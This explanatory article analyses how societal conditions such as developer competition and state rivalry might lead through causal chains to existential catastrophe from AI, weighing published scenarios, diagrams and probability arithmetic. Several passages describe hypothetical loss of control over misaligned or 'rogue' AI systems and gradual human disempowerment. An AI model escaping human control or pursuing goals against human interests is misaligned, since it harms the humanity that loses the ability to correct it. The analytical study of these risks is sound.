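# Causal chains from societal conditions to existential risk from AI: how they are built and how well they are supported

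## What it means to link a societal factor to existential risk from AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Some accounts of how this might happen begin with the technology itself, such as a system that pursues the wrong goal or behaves in a way its makers did not foresee. Others begin earlier, with societal factors, which are the broad conditions in an industry, a state or the international order under which people build and use AI. Examples include competition between companies or states, weak regulation, and neglect of safety research.

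A societal factor raises existential risk from AI if a causal chain connects the two, with each condition or event making the next more likely. Each link in the chain is a separate causal claim. Researchers can study many firms to learn whether companies under commercial pressure test their products less, but they have no precedent for whether a society could recover after losing control of a powerful AI system. Good evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the other, so supporting a chain that includes both requires evidence for each.

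### Existential catastrophe, risk factor and structural risk

Academic study of existential risk largely dates from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. He reserved the new term "existential risk" for dangers to humankind as a whole whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition excludes even a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, which Bostrom classed as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

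Extinction is therefore only one form of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists others, including a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges and an oppressive regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and meaningful human agency as different aspects of a future. For AI, the outcome that analysts most often discuss alongside extinction is a permanent loss of human control over humanity's future. Greaves notes that the replacement of humans by other intelligent and sentient beings need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. However, permanent loss of human control is an existential catastrophe if the term is defined by humanity's potential.

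The current idea of a risk factor comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. Ord's example is war between great powers. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain that humanity might well survive such a war, but the war could push the countries involved towards using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or increase spending on developing worse ones. The idea is older than the term, as Bostrom had already described how an arms race in nanotechnology might end in a globally destructive war.

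Structural risk arises from how AI shapes the incentives of the people around it and how those incentives shape decisions about AI. Early discussions of AI policy tended to divide the dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step of a causal chain, the culprit or the malfunction, and proposed adding a structural perspective. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which scholars still debate, interlocking schedules contributed to the outbreak and scope of the war by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the railways worked as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

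The surroundings also influence the technology. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected the victim in time for an emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash, which commentators first blamed on the car's vision system, was thus an accident with structural causes. One event can therefore fall under more than one heading. A structural risk also need not be existential. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy.

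### How to measure a risk factor

Ord measures a factor's contribution by taking total existential risk over some period with the factor at its present level and subtracting what total risk would be with the factor at its lowest level. For great-power war, the lowest level is no such war at all. In a podcast interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord guessed that guaranteeing no great-power war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He put the total risk at one in six, so by his estimates great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points. These figures are one person's judgements.

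The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical example for AI. Suppose that total existential risk over the century is 10 per cent at the current level of competition between AI developers, and would be 8 per cent if competition were as low as possible. Competition then contributes 2 percentage points. The other 8 would remain even at that minimum, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 10 per cent to competition.

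The contributions of several factors need not add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent probability and can happen only if there is both fierce competition and weak regulation. Removing either condition brings the risk to zero, so by this measure each contributes the full 10 percentage points. Ord explained that once somebody has pressed the button for one factor, the button for another no longer has its stated effect.

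The size of a factor also depends on the size of the risks it affects, so a small proportional increase in a large risk can add more than a large proportional increase in a small one. Ord put existential risk from AI at about one in ten over the century, so a condition that raised it by a tenth would add about one percentage point. He put the risk of extinction from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000. If extreme climate change had a one-in-20 chance of happening and would multiply that pandemic risk by ten, it would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

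Comparing a factor's present level with its lowest level needs care because the present level changes and the lowest level can be ambiguous. Ord later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war and left the situation markedly worse than anyone expected when he was writing the book. The lowest level of competition in AI might mean a single company without rivals, or several companies under a common agreement, and there is no reason to expect total risk to be the same in both cases. An estimate of how much competition contributes to risk therefore means little unless its author says which case is the point of comparison.

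### The example chain

One chain from competition to catastrophe serves well as an example, because its stages are easy to tell apart. It begins with intense competition between frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There follow too little safety work, the release of a dangerously flawed system, loss of control over that system, and irreversible catastrophe. Four links join these five stages:

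1. Competition reduces safety work. Safety work covers the research, testing, monitoring and security that make a system less dangerous, before or after release. The supposed mechanism is competitive pressure, meaning the money, standing or security that a developer expects to lose by moving more slowly than a rival.
2. Too little safety work leads to the release of a dangerously flawed system. For this to hold, the missing work must be work that would have found the flaw or kept the system from release.
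3. The flawed system escapes control. The people responsible for it can no longer correct or stop what it does. Most flaws in software have no such result, so the link needs an account of why this one would.
4. The loss of control is irreversible. Neither the developer nor a government nor anybody else manages to restore human control, or to prevent permanent destruction in the meantime.

Published diagrams of such chains have more stages and many branches, and how much the first stage affects the last depends on how the links combine. Even this simple chain fits more than one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories. An investigator who started from the system's release would probably classify the case as an accident, while one who started from the rivalry between developers would call it structural.

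Competition could also do harm by other routes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that rivalry between states over AI might raise the chance of armed conflict and draw resources away from dealing with other dangers. Neither effect requires a flawed system to escape anyone's control. If one of the four links in the example chain were false, the chain would fail, but competition might still be a risk factor.

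Safety research can be neglected even without competition. A developer with no rivals might do too little because its managers did not believe in the danger, or because few people knew how to do the work. Bostrom adds an economic reason. Reducing existential risk is a global public good, so everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Neglect of this kind enters the chain at the second stage and depends only on links 2, 3 and 4, so a finding that competition has no effect on safety work would not change the case for worrying about it.

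### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that competition "increases existential risk from AI" may mean that competition could lead to catastrophe, that it raises the risk on balance, that it raises the risk by a certain amount, or that doing something about competition would lower the risk. These claims need different evidence, and writers often switch between them without saying so.

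A plausible account of each link is enough to show that a route exists. Much of the work on societal factors stops there, sometimes on purpose. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, trace paths from present-day AI to several existential risks but say that they do not aim to assess AI's net effect. Such work helps people see where a danger might come from, but it does not establish whether the factor makes the world more dangerous overall.

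Whether a factor raises total risk also depends on offsetting paths, through which the same factor lowers risk. Competition might shorten the time for testing, but it might also give each company a reason to expose its rivals' faults, or stop any single company from gaining unchecked power. If the example chain added 3 percentage points to total risk and these other paths removed 4, the route through reduced safety work would be real, but competition would still lower total risk by 1 point. Determining the overall effect therefore requires comparing all the routes, however detailed and convincing the description of the harmful one is.

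The size of a factor's effect is even harder to estimate. Ord guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and he called even this tenfold range very rough. Size matters because money and attention are limited. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he considered the whole idea of risk factors dangerous because almost anything that people already think important, such as better education, bears on existential risk in some way. He said the concept could encourage them to continue general good works at the expense of neglected and more specific problems.

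Even a large and well-measured factor may be a poor target for action. Ord's button removes the factor completely and has no drawbacks, whereas a real policy removes only part of it and has side effects. On the structural view, changing one actor's behaviour often leaves the risk about the same. A developer that slows down to do more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that structural problems often call for coordinated change, and they point out that no overarching legitimate authority can impose it on countries. Acting further down the chain can also make sense. A law requiring thorough testing before release might weaken link 1 without making companies less competitive, much as liability rules and regulators try to do in other industries.

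### Why nobody can test the whole chain

An existential catastrophe has never occurred, so there are no cases to count. Bostrom observed that societies learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters through trial and error, but that they cannot learn to manage existential risks this way.

Other forms of existential catastrophe would leave survivors, but they could not be sure that the loss was permanent. Greaves gives the example of a global totalitarian takeover aided by AI, which an observer shortly afterwards might call an existential catastrophe without knowing for certain that it was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the point more generally, arguing that similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another, so a description of the state of the world is not enough to establish that a loss is irreversible. Link 4 would therefore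 still be partly a forecast after the first three links had occurred.

A single catastrophe also would not reveal how much competition had contributed to it. The measure is the difference between a world with competition at its present level and a world with very little, and only one of these exists at a time. Estimates of natural existential risk can at least draw on a long record. Ord infers from humans' survival for about 2,000 centuries that this risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. Advanced AI has no record of comparable length.

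Researchers can still study the links one at a time, though not equally well. Links 1 and 2 have counterparts in ordinary industries. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the Uber case, competitive pressure led to a missing safeguard, which led to a death. Such findings may not carry over to existential risk, because engineers who take chances with a car may behave differently if they believe a mistake could kill everyone, including themselves. For link 3, researchers can study smaller failures of control. No instance of link 4 has been observed at any scale, so the case for it has to rest on scenarios, models and judgement.

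## Scenarios and diagrams that trace the chains

Nobody can observe a complete chain from a societal factor to an existential catastrophe, so analysts usually begin by describing one. They write a scenario of how events might unfold, or draw a diagram in which arrows stand for the supposed causal links. Scenarios and diagrams can show that a coherent route is possible, but not how often events would follow it, how much the factor adds to total risk, or whether its harmful effects outweigh its helpful ones. More formal methods, such as Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis or models that attach a number to each step, also require someone to first describe the possible routes.

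### Races, organisations and dangerous releases

Critch and Krueger wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) for AI researchers who already worried about human extinction and wanted to know which technical work might help. Their scenarios concern "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the world and that humans could not stop. They call such a system misaligned if humanity would be unlikely to survive its effect on the world. They work backwards from extinction in two steps.

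The deployment of a misaligned prepotent system is the last step before extinction. Critch and Krueger divide such events into five types, according to the part the developers play. In uncoordinated development, no single team is mainly responsible for the system. In the other four types, one team is mainly responsible. That team may not recognise how powerful the system is (unrecognised prepotence) or that it is misaligned (unrecognised misalignment). If the team recognises both, the system may be deployed without its agreement (involuntary deployment) or with it (voluntary deployment).

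Four "hazardous social conditions" make these events more likely: unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans by AI, human enfeeblement (people growing mentally or physically weaker because machines do everything for them), and poor public and scientific discussion of existential safety. Critch and Krueger do not claim that this list is complete.

In their account, a race between two teams can contribute to all five types of event. The teams may divert resources from safety to capability and so fail to notice that a system is powerful or misaligned. Precautions against theft and accidental release are harder to put in place in a hurry. A military or terrorist group might deploy its system deliberately, in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors.

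Link 2 of the example chain, from too little safety work to the release of a dangerously flawed system, therefore covers several different events. Better testing might reveal misalignment, but it would not prevent theft. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and the system acquires that ability from an algorithm that Group B publishes. Each group could have tested its own product thoroughly and found nothing wrong. The missing safety work is an assessment of how the two products might combine, which neither group had much reason to do alone.

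The four conditions are unevenly supported. Critch and Krueger support their account of races with earlier theoretical work and their own reasoning about incentives. For enfeeblement, they cite research into how internet and media use affects health, but note that much of it is observational rather than experimental, which makes it hard to base clear policy on. For poor discussion, they compare AI with climate change, where people's beliefs correlate strongly with their political party. They say they are not predicting that any of their scenarios will happen.

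*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers similar ground for a wider audience and illustrates it with short stories. It distinguishes four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failure, and "rogue" AI that pursues goals against human interests. The example chain includes the last three, beginning with a race, continuing with a failure inside a company, and ending with a system that nobody can control.

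Their story about military competition begins with officials asking AI systems for advice. A new weapon then makes surprise attacks faster, so each side lets its systems retaliate without waiting for a human decision. Military leaders would prefer that every country automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. Eventually one system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, and the automated exchange is over before anyone understands how it started.

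Two historical cases make this story more credible. In the 2010 Flash Crash, a feedback loop between trading algorithms wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not pass it on, whereas an automated system might have. The cases support the claim that automated systems can escalate an error quickly and a human in the chain can stop one, but they provide no evidence of how willing governments would be to remove the human. For that step, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on an argument about incentives. Using illustrative figures, they argue that leaders who face a 99 per cent chance of losing a war might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction instead.

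In the story about organisational failure, a company's chief risk officer warns that its next model could help people hack into critical systems. The other executives overrule the warning, and one points out that competitors have done much less. After the release, a hacker gets unusually far into a bank's network before being caught. The company fixes that particular weakness and treats the episode as proof that its procedures work. The risk officer resigns but cannot speak publicly because of a non-disparagement agreement. Terrorists later use a more powerful model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The executives use competition mainly as an excuse, and they might have made the same decisions without any rivals.

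Hendrycks and colleagues also make this point with real disasters. They attribute three partly to competition: the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in only 25 months and whose fuel tank could explode in rear collisions; the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people; and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, where a pesticide company had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. They also list disasters that happened with little competitive pressure, including the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk.

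These cases show that disasters can happen with or without competition. They cannot show whether competition makes disasters more frequent, because the list leaves out every organisation that faced strong competition and had no disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless believe that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that rivals did not cooperate to end their race. Supporting that claim requires comparing the probabilities of different causes, and neither the stories nor the disasters provide those probabilities.

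In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make the even broader claim that competitive pressure is a "risk amplifier", a condition that makes every category of AI risk more likely and more severe. This holds only if competitive pressure raises each risk more than it lowers it, which sorting risks into categories cannot establish.

### A diagram of state rivalry

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of the many routes by which existing and near-term AI might affect existential risk. Current AI is on the left. Blue nodes represent its effects on cybersecurity, social media, and states' relations with each other, with corporations and with citizens. A yellow box contains general risk factors, such as poor political decision-making and the diversion of resources from other dangers. Red nodes represent the existential risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss six: nuclear weapons,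 pandemics, environmental catastrophe, natural disasters, a stable repressive regime and unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI system of at least human-level general ability whose values conflict with humanity's.

The diagram's arrows, or edges, come in seven main colours. Each colour stands for a mechanism, and the key lists where to find support for it.

| Colour | Mechanism | Where the edges lead | Support listed in the key |
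|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan | AI arms race | From relations between states to unaligned AGI and diverted resources | The paper's own discussion |
| Orange | War between great powers | From relations between states to nuclear and biological risk | The paper's own discussion |
| Red | Deliberate misuse of AI | From current AI to biological risk and social media | The paper's own discussion and one outside report |
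| Green | Emissions from training AI | From current AI to environmental risk | The paper's own discussion and five outside works |
| Yellow | Surveillance | From relations between states and citizens to a repressive regime | The paper's own discussion and six outside works |
| Magenta | Lobbying and regulation | From relations between states and corporations to poor political decisions | The paper's own discussion |
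| Blue | Changes in collective behaviour | From social media to general risk factors, biological risk and environmental risk | The paper's own discussion and three outside works |

The route from state rivalry to unaligned AGI resembles the example chain, with states in place of companies. It begins with AI's effect on relations between states. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote a United States commission that said the country's technological predominance was under threat, and they cite China's 2017 plan for AI development. These documents are reasonable evidence that governments saw AI as a matter of national rivalry.

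The next step is an arms race. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that belief in a threat, correct or not, may be enough to encourage one. A race might then discourage international coordination and safety precautions. They write that some of these trends were already emerging, but cite no study there that measures them. They call it "conceivable" that an "AI cold war" could have wider effects on armed conflict and divert resources. They compare the diversion of resources to COVID-19, which some commentators feared would distract governments from climate change and nuclear proliferation.

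The last and shortest step is a single conditional claim that deploying an AGI could be catastrophic if developers are still cutting corners when somebody builds it. This claim covers links 2, 3 and 4, but it does not explain which flaw the missing precautions would have caught, how the system would escape control, or why nobody could restore control afterwards. Most of what is in dispute about AI risk therefore falls within the single cyan edge that represents this step.

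An edge with more citations may still be only partly supported. For the green edge, which points to existential climate catastrophe, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and another that the whole technology industry produced 3 to 3.6 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. These figures support the claim that AI adds to emissions, but they do not show whether it adds enough to noticeably change the chance of such a catastrophe.

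Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude from the diagram that relations between states deserve particular attention, because tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk. Surveillance seems less important to them because it affects only the risk of a repressive regime. They call such deductions "speculative at best", since they depend on how strong each connection is and how large each risk is to begin with.

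Another weakness of counting connections is that the count depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between categories. State relations connect directly to only three red nodes (unaligned AGI, nuclear risk and biological risk), so the total of five presumably includes routes through the general risk factors. An analyst who merged nuclear and biological weapons into one category of war would get a lower count without any change in the world. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made such a choice when they gave cybersecurity its own node, although they say it could be treated as part of relations between states.

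### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Most of the routes described so far lead to one decisive moment, such as a deployment or an attack. Ord likewise describes an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment at which humanity fails. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

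She takes the structure of this pathway from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts influence one another. It has four stages:

1. **Perturbation.** Something goes wrong locally, such as a software fault or corrupted data.
2. **Propagation.** Connections carry the disturbance elsewhere, as when the failure of one power station puts strain on the rest of a grid.
3. **Cascade.** The effects feed on one another and grow. One AI system may build on another's mistake, for example, and pass on a larger one.
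4. **Transition.** The system crosses a threshold, after which even a small further shock changes it abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to attack, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and distrust caused by disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the collapse may become irreversible.

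Competition between states is part of the story's background, with the world economy split into a bloc led by the United States and another centred on China. However, the story does not require one flawed system to escape its developer's control, so evidence against link 3 of the example chain would do little to weaken it. The story depends heavily on a version of link 4, the claim that the damage would be permanent.

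Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reply to doubts that a crisis can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies recovered from the pandemic, and the connections that carry damage between countries can also carry help. Her pathway includes partial recoveries, with fragility increasing overall, but she assumes that societies would suffer damage faster than they repair it.

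Another objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how AI interacts with society and could guide the search for early warning signs. But warning signs are useful only if analysts know roughly where the danger begins, and she leaves setting those thresholds to other work. She also acknowledges that researchers have yet to develop suitable dynamic models and validate them with historical data and controlled experiments. For now, it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis.

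*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a less violent process. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to rely less on people. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to competitors that automate, and a government that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals.

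As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them, and voting and consumer choice may lose much of their force. When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another, because economic power influences both politics and culture. Kulveit and co-authors conclude that humanity could lose its influence and be effectively unable to regain it, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

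Earlier work contains parts of this chain. Critch and Krueger describe automated corporations that trade among themselves until humans have nothing left to bargain with. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story that starts with people delegating emails to AI and ends with a population that no longer has the skills to govern itself. Of the stories discussed here, theirs gives the clearest account of why a loss of control might be permanent: people depend on the systems too much to switch them off.

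Competition works differently in this process than in the example chain. It does harm by encouraging institutions to replace people, so the process could continue even if every developer tested its systems thoroughly and every system worked as intended.

One objection to the argument is that earlier machines also displaced workers, yet people found new work and kept their political influence. Kulveit and co-authors reply that AI could compete with humans in almost all mental work, including any new jobs that automation creates. The strength of this reply depends on how capable and cheap AI becomes. Critics can also object that if each system faithfully serves its user, people could use their systems to defend their interests. The reply is that aligning individual systems is not enough, because users would still face pressure to hand over tasks even if they would all prefer to do so more slowly.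 Governments might still intervene while voters have enough influence to make them. The argument gives reasons to think intervention would be difficult, but it does not show that it would fail.

### A diagram built from published studies

Climate change research offers a more demanding way to draw a chain. In *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) set out to gather empirical evidence on how climate change could lead through food insecurity to the collapse of societies. They used a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect conditions that influence one another and may lead back to where they began. For example, crop failure might cause conflict, which might in turn reduce the next harvest.

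Richards and colleagues first reviewed research on societal collapse and existential risk to decide which conditions tend to determine whether a society collapses. They used these conditions as measurable proxies for collapse. They then searched for data-based studies of contemporary societies that connected climate change, food insecurity and the proxies, and combined the reported connections into a diagram. Each arrow therefore represents a link that someone has found evidence for, whereas the cyan edge in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram represents a link that the two authors consider plausible.

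The method also shows readers that some links have less support than others, because the studies that Richards and colleagues found vary in their methods and in the places and periods they cover. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, describe the result as a picture of cascades that climate change could set off because people designed their institutions around the present climate. *Reframing global warming for better risk management*, a Cambridge thesis that uses the same type of diagram, reports thousands of feedback loops.

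Even so, a diagram can have evidence for every arrow and still lack evidence for the whole route. One study might find that drought raised food prices in one country, and another that high food prices led to unrest in a different country twenty years later. Together they would not show that drought caused unrest through food prices in either country. The links may also work differently in a climate much hotter than any in the data. And because the diagram uses proxies for collapse, it cannot establish how often societies with those conditions go on to collapse, or whether they would recover.

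An AI diagram built to the same standard would probably have many studies behind link 1 and no direct observations behind link 4. Readers could then see which links lack direct evidence, which is difficult when every arrow looks the same. A lack of direct observations for one link would not make the chain false.

### How detail affects belief

Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely when it actually makes it less likely. The probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one alone:

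P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how readily people violate this rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The first description can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

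Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in forecasts. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its version required an extra event. A break in relations is easier to imagine when the scenario includes a cause, such as the invasion.

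AI scenarios often include specific causes that the outcome does not require. The overruled risk officer and the hacker in Hendrycks and colleagues' story make it easy to picture how a company might release a dangerous model, but a company could do so without either of them. The complete story is therefore less probable than the general claim it illustrates. It shows how the outcome could come about, but the ease of imagining it is not a measure of its probability.

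Some plots are also more appealing than others. Beard and Hobson compare modern accounts of catastrophe with ancient flood myths, in which an outside force strikes humanity in a single event because of humanity's own failings. One of their examples is an AI that people develop too hastily and that eliminates them because it is indifferent to human values. This plot is close to the example chain. They argue that slow processes arising from blameless aspects of human nature make poorer stories and attract less attention. They also stress that ideas are not wrong just because old myths influenced them.

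Dismissing a broad claim because one story in its favour is improbable would be just as mistaken. If there are many ways to lose control of an AI system, each could be unlikely while the chance that at least one happens is considerable. Critch and Krueger's questions about developers are useful here because they are designed to place every deployment of a misaligned prepotent system under one of the five types, so the classification does not depend on any single story being true.

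## How links combine, and when a chain fails to carry an effect

Even when every link in a causal chain is real, the first stage can have little or no effect on the last. Probability theory shows how large the effect is and what assumptions the calculation requires. All the numbers given here for AI are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real risks.

### The product rule

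Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never develop it and some non-smokers do. Probabilistic theories of causation allow for this because their central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), is that a cause changes the probability of its effect. The risk difference measures this change as the probability of the outcome when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. If 70 per cent of companies under intense competition do too little safety work, and 30 per cent of other companies do, the risk difference is 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

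Take a chain of three events, A → B → C, each of which either happens or does not. P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given that A happens. C may follow whether or not B happens, so its probability when A happens is the sum of two cases:

P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + [1 − P(B | A)] × P(C | not B)

This equation assumes that A affects C only through B. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this condition "screening off". For example, unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection, so among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way. In the example chain, screening off means that once a company has released a dangerously flawed system, the level of competition no longer affects whether the system escapes control.

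The same equation applies when A does not happen:

P(C | not A) = P(B | not A) × P(C | B) + [1 − P(B | not A)] × P(C | not B)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the product rule:

P(C | A) − P(C | not A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)]

The risk difference of the whole chain is the product of the risk differences of its links. In *Screening off generalized*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021) trace the mathematics to a 1956 book by Reichenbach. For a chain longer than A → B → C, an analyst can treat A → C as a single link, add the next stage and repeat the step, if each stage depends only on the one before it.

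Here is the example chain with invented probabilities:

| Link | Probability of the later stage if the earlier one happens | Probability if it does not | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Competition → too little safety work | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 2. Too little safety work → dangerous release | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| 3. Dangerous release → loss of control | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 4. Loss of control → irreversible catastrophe | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1 |

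The product is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0024, so intense competition adds 0.24 percentage points to the risk. Working through the table stage by stage gives the same difference, with a probability of catastrophe of 1.32 per cent with intense competition and 1.08 per cent without it. Most of the risk in this example remains when competition is low, because companies sometimes neglect safety or lose control of systems for other reasons.

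The product rule multiplies differences between probabilities. Some risk estimates instead multiply the probabilities of the stages themselves, which measures something different and is disputed for separate reasons.

No risk difference can be larger than 1, so an effect can only stay the same or shrink as it passes along the chain. Causation can also weaken along a chain in law. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses Regina v. Faulkner, in which a carelessly lit match led, through burning rum and several further events, to the death of an executive. His widow sued, but the court ruled that lighting the match was not a legal cause of his death. A court may reasonably stop assigning responsibility at some distance from the act, but even a small effect on existential risk may matter because the outcome is so bad.

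Describing a chain in more detail does not make it weaker. Link 2 could be split into two steps, in which the missing work leaves a flaw undiscovered and the undiscovered flaw then leads to release. If these steps had risk differences of 0.6 and 0.5, their product would still be 0.3.

### How errors multiply

Suppose each of the four values could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all four are too high, the true values are 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and their product is 0.00015. If all four are too low, they are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the product is 0.0384. The effect of competition could then be anywhere from 0.015 to 3.84 percentage points, a 256-fold range, because each of the four links has a fourfold range and these multiply.

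The true effect is at one end of this range only if every error is in the same direction. If each value is equally likely to be half or double the truth, and the errors are independent, the chance of reaching either end is only one in eight. Otherwise the true effect lies between 0.06 and 0.96 percentage points, which is still a 16-fold range. However, the errors may not be independent, because someone who is generally pessimistic about AI may overestimate all four links.

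Better evidence on one link would still leave wide uncertainty about the whole chain. Evidence from ordinary industries helps most with link 1, but even if researchers established that link's value exactly, the other three would still leave a 64-fold range.

### When two true links do not make a chain

A can raise the probability of B, and B can raise the probability of C, without A raising the probability of C, so probability-raising is not always transitive. In one medical case, the assumption that it is transitive was dangerous.

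*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug developed against ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. Researchers used the arrhythmias as a stand-in for cardiac death. The drug reduced arrhythmias, which were associated with cardiac death, so it was approved. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

Eells and Sober (1983), in *Probabilistic causality and the question of transitivity*, proved a condition under which the inference is safe. The condition is screening off, and the product rule makes it easy to see why it works: if both links have positive risk differences, their product is positive too. When A affects C by some route other than B, the product is only part of the answer. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an equation that holds in either case:

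P(C | A) − P(C | not A) = (product of the two risk differences) + K₁ + K₂

K₁ = [P(C | A and B) − P(C | not A and B)] × P(B | A) × P(B | not A) ÷ P(B)

K₁ measures the difference that A still makes to C among cases where B happens. K₂ is the same expression with "not B" in place of B throughout. Both are zero when B screens off A from C. If they are positive, A raises the probability of C by more than the product. If they are negative and their sum is larger in magnitude than the product, A lowers the probability of C even though both links are real.

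*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele posed about how a chain can fail in drug trials. Might the treatment do harm by a route that bypasses the intermediate measure? Might a confounder explain why the intermediate measure and the final outcome are correlated? Might the people whose intermediate measure changes with treatment be different from the people in whom that measure affects the outcome? Each question has a counterpart for claims about AI.

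### Offsetting paths

A cancer drug can affect survival through offsetting paths. It may lengthen life by shrinking tumours but shorten it by being toxic. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that if the risk of lethal toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit, patients may not live any longer, even though the intermediate measure improves.

In the example chain, competition adds 0.24 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by reducing safety work. Suppose it also lowers the risk by 0.30 points because companies expose dangerous flaws in their rivals' systems. If the two effects add, the net effect is 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06 points, so competition makes catastrophe slightly less likely even though all four links in the chain are real.

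The two effects may not simply add, because a rival might find the same flaw that the missing tests would have found. The rival's scrutiny would then already have weakened link 2, so an analyst who both lowers the value of link 2 and subtracts 0.30 points would count the benefit twice.

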